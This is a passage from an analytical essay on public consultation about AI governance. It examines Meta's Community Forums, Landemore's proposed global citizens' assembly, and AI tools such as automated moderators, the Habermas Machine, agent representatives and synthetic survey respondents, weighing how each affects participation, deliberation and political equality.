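Meta and Stanford defend consultation even at L1. Broxmeyer (2024), Meta's governance director, argues in *Leading the Way in Governance Innovation With Community Forums on AI* that openness produces better and safer products, and that other companies, researchers and governments can use the published results. Stanford CDDRL's *Deliberative Democracy and the Ethical Challenges of Generative AI* starts from a more demanding principle, that people affected by a policy have a right to discuss it and to understand the reasons for it. By that standard,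 Meta owes participants an explanation of what it did with their advice. The company promised in 2025 to publish more about this, and Stanford committed to holding calls with participants from every forum since 2022.

What Meta has published so far is thin:

- The forum on harassment in virtual reality "played a direct role" in the addition of mute assist, a form of automatic speech detection, to the tools for creators on its Horizon platform.
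- The October 2023 forum guided features such as user notifications, informed the company's strategy on chatbot memory and helped one team choose a more neutral default style for AI agents, according to Meta's *Our 2023 Community Forum on Generative AI*.
- Meta's *Our 2024 Community Forum on Generative AI* summarises the October 2024 findings without naming a product change.
- Product teams receive briefings on the glasses forum, according to Meta's *2025 Community Forum on Wearables*, which names no change either.

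All of these accounts come from Meta, and they appear to have no independent confirmation. Mute assist is the clearest case because it is a specific feature, but it did not come from a forum on AI chatbots or agents. Meta does not explain what it would have done without the forums, so it may have already planned even the named changes. The result on memory also suited Meta, which wanted to personalise its chatbots. A plan that Meta dropped because participants opposed it would be more persuasive evidence. More than 70% of participants in each country wanted chatbots to avoid romantic relationships, but Meta's account of how the 2023 forum affected its products does not mention the subject.

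Other companies have responded similarly. Joelle Pineau, Cohere's chief AI officer, said that the industry-wide forum's findings "underscore the importance of our key focus areas". She may well be right, but her statement presents the findings as support for Cohere's existing priorities.

### A global assembly

Landemore wants a process that the companies would help to start but not own. *Why picking citizens at random could be the best way to govern* (Landemore, Sorota and Tang, 2023) argued for choosing citizens by lot to govern AI. Landemore recalls that the three called for in-person deliberation around the world, ending in a global citizens' assembly. Her August 2026 proposal keeps the assembly but puts it last, because she fears that AI is advancing too quickly to wait for it.

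In the first of Landemore's three stages, the companies' chatbots would ask hundreds of millions of people what they want from AI, and this would produce a draft constitution within months. In the second, people would discuss and revise the draft together online. In the third, local and national citizens' assemblies, ideally combined with referendums, would feed into a global assembly with the power to approve, amend or replace the earlier text. Landemore suggests that the United Nations convene the global assembly. She also asks Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, to turn the Community Forums into a permanent global institution.

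The first stage would greatly increase participation but bring back self-selection. If 1% of a billion users replied, 10 million people would have taken part, yet the result would still be off by 99% of the difference between their views and those of the users who did not reply. Landemore accepts that an unrepresentative draft would have limited legitimacy. She replies that early democratic constitutions excluded women, and that later generations corrected them instead of starting again. That is a good argument for beginning imperfectly only if the people left out can change the result later. In her plan, their main opportunity to do so is the third stage, which is the slowest and needs public money and government cooperation.

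Even the finished constitution would not be legally binding. Landemore compares it to the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. No court can enforce the Declaration, but governments and campaigners invoke it, and violating it can damage the violator's reputation. Such a constitution would put more pressure on Meta than a survey report that Meta commissioned on questions it chose itself, but Meta would still make the final decision about its products.

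## Could AI tools let far more people deliberate as equals?

Landemore's plan relies on AI to collect and combine the views of hundreds of millions of people, which human moderators could not do. Whether this would ease the trilemma depends on how much of the work the software does. People still do the deliberating if a program only keeps time in their meeting, but perhaps not if it speaks for people who are absent.

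### Moderating small groups

Stanford's Online Deliberation Platform, which hosted the industry-wide forum of November 2025, uses an automated moderator to share out speaking turns and keep video discussions to a timed agenda. Enríquez, Pei and Pentland (2026), in *Position*, say this gives people a fair chance to speak regardless of assertiveness or status.

Participants seem to rate an automated moderator as highly as a human one. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2023 comparison by Lodewijk Gelauff and colleagues. Groups with the automated moderator gave ratings as high as groups with human moderators on several questions, including whether the discussion was valuable and whether it considered opposing arguments. Fishkin and Siu were among Gelauff's co-authors, so this was not an independent test. Ratings also can't measure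 whether people had equal influence.

Automated moderation removes the need for more human moderators as a sample grows. In groups of ten, a sample of 500 needs 50 moderators, and a sample of 50,000 needs 5,000. If software moderated all those groups at once, the larger sample would raise each person's chance of selection in a country of 200 million adults from 1 in 400,000 to 1 in 4,000. This would increase participation without letting people select themselves. It would also cut the margin of error from 4.4 percentage points to 0.44, though that has little practical value.

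Replacing human moderators with software would save less on Deliberation Day, Fishkin and Ackerman's proposed national holiday. If 150 million people met in groups of 15, they would need 10 million moderators. At, say, $300 each, the moderators would cost $3 billion, a fifth of the $15 billion paid to participants. Software would remove that cost and the need to find so many moderators, but the payments to participants would remain.

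### Combining what people write

AI can also combine contributions from people who never meet. On Polis, an open-source platform, participants submit short statements and vote on other people's. The software groups participants by how they vote and identifies statements that have support across the groups. In 2023 Anthropic, which develops Claude, and the non-profit Collective Intelligence Project used Polis to draft a public constitution, or list of principles, for training a chatbot. About 1,000 Americans proposed more than 1,100 statements and cast about 38,000 votes.

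These participants had more influence over the agenda than those in Meta's forums, who could not add proposals to the final survey. But they deliberated much less. They cast about 38 votes each, mostly on single sentences, and Polis did not let them reply to each other directly. This prevents hostile exchanges, but it also lets people reject a principle without reading an argument for it.

The Habermas Machine, which Michael Henry Tessler, Michiel Bakker and colleagues at Google DeepMind presented in 2024, works with people's reasons as well as their votes. This AI mediator, named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, tries to find common ground in five steps:

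1. Each member of a group writes a short opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.
2. A language model drafts a number of candidate group statements, for example 32.
3. A second model, trained on earlier participants' rankings, predicts how each member would rank the candidates.
4. A voting rule called the Schulze method combines the predicted rankings and selects the statements the group will see.
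5. Members rank these statements themselves and write critiques of the winner. The system then drafts revised statements, and the members rank those too.

The Schulze method compares statements in pairs. Suppose two members of a five-person group would rank three statements A, B, C, two would rank them C, B, A, and one would rank them B, A, C. Only one member puts B first, but three of the five prefer it to A and three prefer it to C, so B wins. The method therefore favours a compromise that most members can accept over a statement that only a few strongly prefer.

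The system treats members equally only if its predictions are accurate. If the model wrongly predicted that the fifth member would rank the statements A, B, C, then A would win by three to two against each of the others. Tessler and colleagues warn that such errors may be more common for people who struggle to express their views or who write in non-standard English. They suggest letting participants see and correct the predictions. The members' own rankings are a further check, but members can't choose a statement the system has already discarded.

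In the 2024 experiments, people endorsed the machine's statements more than those of human mediators. The machine produced its statements in seconds, while the mediators took several minutes. Revising the statements after critiques increased approval, and groups were less divided afterwards. The findings also held in a demographically representative UK sample. But the groups had no more than five members, so the experiments did not show that the system could mediate among thousands.

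The first statements reflected majority and minority views in proportion to their numbers, but the revised ones gave minority views more weight than that. If four people favour a lower voting age and one opposes it, the opponent's objections may shape more than a fifth of the final text. That departs from political equality, although it may be a reasonable way to find words that everyone can accept. Tessler and colleagues point out that designers can change the voting rule to give minorities more weight. Someone has to choose that weight, and the participants may have no say in the choice.

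### Can an AI mediator solve the trilemma?

Tessler and colleagues, several of whom helped build the Habermas Machine, argue that AI mediation could help with all three values but has not yet resolved the conflict between them. Their case on participation rests mainly on the amount of text that leading models can process at once, which grew about a thousandfold between 2022 and 2025. A model could therefore take in far more opinions than a human mediator. But the result would be hard to check. A statement that combines 1,000 opinions might be too bland to be useful or might include opinions nobody expressed, and few people would read all the originals to find out.

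They propose combining opinions in stages. A thousand residents would form 100 tables of ten, and the system would find common ground at each table. It would then combine the tables' statements in clusters of ten, and finally combine the ten resulting statements. Residents could inspect the statement at every stage. For 200 million adults, this would take nine stages.

Combining in stages can distort the result, however. Suppose nine people sit at three tables of three, and four of them favour a ban. If two of the four sit at one table and two at another, the ban has a majority at two of the three tables, even though five of the nine oppose it. Random seating would make this less likely in large groups, and the Habermas Machine is designed to find common ground rather than simply follow the majority. But small errors could add up over nine stages. Tessler and colleagues say the method needs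 testing.

The case for the Habermas Machine is weakest on deliberation, because the system was not designed to judge whether opinions are well informed. Tessler and colleagues suggest adding an AI expert that uses vetted sources to answer questions, or a coach that helps people express their views, though they acknowledge that a coach could also manipulate people. Participants in the experiments never addressed one another directly, which let them write more freely but gave them less chance to build trust or question someone who disagreed.

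The machine also produces a joint statement, whereas the Deliberative Poll avoids one because Fishkin thinks the need to agree distorts discussion. Participants in 2024 almost never reported unwanted pressure to adopt a view. But they had nothing at stake, and Tessler and colleagues ask whether people would take part in good faith if the result affected a real decision. Participants could exaggerate their opinions to pull the statement towards their own views.

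### Speaking for people

An agent representative goes further than a mediator by interviewing a person and then arguing for that person's views in a discussion with other agents. In *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*, Anthis, Burke and colleagues (2026) tested this with 746 Americans, recruited online with quotas for age, gender, race and political affiliation. The task was to divide a budget among four priorities in AI safety. On privacy, for example, the priorities included limits on government surveillance and consent for the use of personal data.

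Every participant tried three procedures in random order. In direct discussion, the participant debated with four AI agents that played invented people. In another, an agent interviewed the participant and took their place in the discussion. In the third, a single AI model interviewed the participant and wrote the budget alone, using that interview and four invented ones.

Participants preferred to take part directly, rating direct discussion 7.6 out of 10, agent representatives 6.9 and the single AI 6.1. Anthis and colleagues report that representatives closed 68% of the gap in satisfaction between the single AI and direct discussion, and 82% of the gap in perceived fairness. The table shows how far each procedure outscored the single AI, in standardised units, and the share of the gap that representatives closed.

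| Measure | Representative | Direct discussion | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction questionnaire after each procedure | 0.26 | 0.38 | 68% |
| Comparison of all three at the end | 0.33 | 0.57 | 58% |
| Satisfaction ratings during each procedure | 0.08 | 0.20 | 40% |
| Fairness of the procedure | 0.25 | 0.30 | 82% |

Dividing the rounded fairness scores gives 83%. The 68% matches the most favourable of the three measures of satisfaction. The fairness result is stronger because the difference between representatives and direct discussion was not statistically significant.

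"Direct discussion" meant debating with four AI agents, so neither result compares representatives with a discussion among humans. Some participants also struggled to keep up with the agents. When Anthis and colleagues asked people whether they would prefer an agent or a discussion with other humans, respondents split evenly, but they had not tried the human discussion.

### Does being represented count as participation?

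Giving an interview to influence a policy is participation in Fishkin's broad sense, and if most adults did it, that could qualify as mass participation. But the AI agents would do the deliberating. A person who spends ten minutes stating an opinion has done about as much as someone who answers a survey, and has no more reason to reconsider that opinion.

In the study, participants changed their own budgets by an average of 15.4 percentage points when they discussed them directly and 13.9 when an agent represented them. The difference is statistically significant but small. It is unclear how much of either change reflects learning, because people may divide a budget differently the second time even if nothing happens in between, and the study had no comparison group that simply answered twice.

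The gap would probably widen in practice. Anthis and colleagues think that agents could help people contribute to many more discussions than they could attend, including discussions of confidential information that companies or governments cannot share. People would not follow these debates and might not be allowed to read them. Lafont's objection to blind deference would then apply, even though each person had an agent in the discussion.

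The agents' own deliberation may also be shallow. Anthis and colleagues first ran 1,000 discussions in which agents represented simulated people and wrote rules for swarms of AI agents. Every discussion ended at the earliest possible round because the agents already agreed. The researchers switched to budgets because spending more on one priority means spending less on another, which forces disagreement. Agents that agree so readily on open questions may not consider opposing arguments as carefully as deliberation requires.

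Political equality is at risk too. In another 5,947 simulated discussions, Anthis and colleagues measured influence by how closely the final budget matched the one each simulated person wanted. Each person's score is 100 minus half the sum of the differences between the two budgets. If someone wants to split the money 40/30/20/10 and the group chooses 25/25/25/25, the differences add up to 40, so the score is 80.

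Simulated people had more influence when they told their agents to write longer messages, cooperate less or state their preferences as numbers. Agents that spoke later also had more influence, and agents based on Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 had more than those based on models from four other companies. Telling agents to argue more analytically made no significant difference. People who know how to instruct an agent, or who can afford a better one, could therefore gain influence without offering better arguments.

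These effects come from simulations, but the human participants may also want pushy agents. Those who received a less cooperative agent were more inclined than average to prefer representation over direct discussion. If everyone gave their agent the same aggressive instructions, the advantage might disappear, but the discussion would probably get worse. Organisers could instead use the same model for everyone and limit how often each agent speaks. Anthis and colleagues suggest speaking limits but have not tested them.

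### Simulated people

An even cheaper option is to skip the interviews and ask a model to answer as a sample of the public would. Some early results were encouraging. *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) describes a project that built simulated versions, or "digital twins", of more than 2,000 people from their answers to over 500 questions. The twins matched their humans' answers 72% of the time on questions the model had not seen. That was 88% of the rate at which people repeated their own answers, which implies a rate of about 82% (0.72/0.88).

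Synthetic respondents can match most individual answers and still produce a poor poll, because the remaining errors may all point in the same direction. Smith (2026), in *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?*, reports a test by the Pew Research Center, a non-partisan polling organisation, in which synthetic respondents estimated public opinion poorly and were especially inaccurate for Republicans and Black adults. Smith (2026), in *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion*, adds that the synthetic respondents tended to exaggerate differences between demographic groups and made some opinions look almost universal.

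This is a failure of political equality as well as accuracy. Unlike a random sample, a simulated one represents some groups less accurately than others, and adding more simulated people repeats the same mistakes. Scimex's *AI 'digital twins' are just 'funhouse mirrors'* summarises research in which twins tended to be more accurate for people with high education and income. The twins' answers were also more optimistic about technology than those of the people they imitated, which is a serious flaw in a consultation on AI.

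Simulated respondents may be least accurate on the questions where consultation is most useful. In *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?*, Morris, Leff and Enns report that simulated respondents came within about 2 points of real polls on approval of President Trump and voting intentions for Congress, which pollsters ask about constantly. On newer or less prominent questions, the error reached 12.8 points. Questions about how an AI agent should use someone's medical records are closer to this second group. The polling firm Verasight, which published the study, has a commercial interest in human respondents, but the findings are consistent with Pew's. Even an accurate simulation of current opinion would not show how people's views would change after deliberation.

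An agent representative starts from a real interview, so it has a better basis than a simulated respondent. But a short interview cannot cover every proposal in a debate. The agent has to predict the person's views on the rest, and its predictions may be less accurate for the same groups.

### Cost is only one part of the problem

Enríquez and colleagues are optimistic about using AI for mass deliberation, but they reject AI that speaks or decides for people. They argue that AI can prompt people to reflect, summarise thousands of contributions and moderate discussions at little extra cost per participant. They estimate that the cost of running models falls roughly tenfold a year for tasks of equivalent quality. They also expect translation and simpler language to bring in people whom traditional meetings exclude.

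Their case is convincing on the cost of organising discussion, one of the three conditions behind the trilemma. They acknowledge that the tools have worked in carefully designed settings but not yet reliably across real deployments. For example, AI summaries can under-represent minority views and change with the order of the contributions. The Habermas Machine gave minority views too much weight after critiques, so we can't assume that AI synthesis consistently favours either the majority or the minority.

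Cheaper discussion does much less to overcome rational ignorance. In the earlier example, an informed vote on romantic chatbots was worth at most a hundredth of a cent to the voter. Suppose a good AI tutor cuts the time needed to understand the issue from an evening to ten minutes. For someone who values their time at $20 an hour, those ten minutes still cost $3.33, about 33,000 times the benefit. So the tutor would mainly help people who already want to learn, out of duty or curiosity.

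As a partial answer, Enríquez and colleagues propose prompting people to reflect when they first encounter a contentious topic. Social media platforms already use short prompts to discourage abusive posts. In a 2025 experiment by Enríquez, an AI reduced extreme positions by asking people to explain their views, without giving them new information. Such prompts could reach people who would never attend a forum. But they fall short of deliberation, because people get no balanced briefing and don't have to answer anyone who disagrees.

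Self-selection is just as hard to overcome. With a 30-point gap between participants and everyone else, raising participation from 1% to 10% would cut the error only from 29.7 points to 27. Halving the gap as well would cut it to 13.5. Translation and shorter sessions might do this by attracting different people, but a tool that appeals mostly to AI enthusiasts could widen the gap. Anthis and colleagues found that people who already used AI or viewed it favourably were more satisfied with all three of their procedures.

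Running many more random samples is a more promising use of cheap moderation. If 4 million of 200 million adults took part each year, each adult could take part once every 50 years, much as Athenians took turns on the Council of 500. Paying each participant $100 would cost $400 million a year. Most people would still have no part in any particular decision, and the samples would represent the public only if most of those invited agreed to come. At the 13% take-up estimated for Meta's 2023 forum, organisers would need to invite about 31 million people a year to fill 4 million places.
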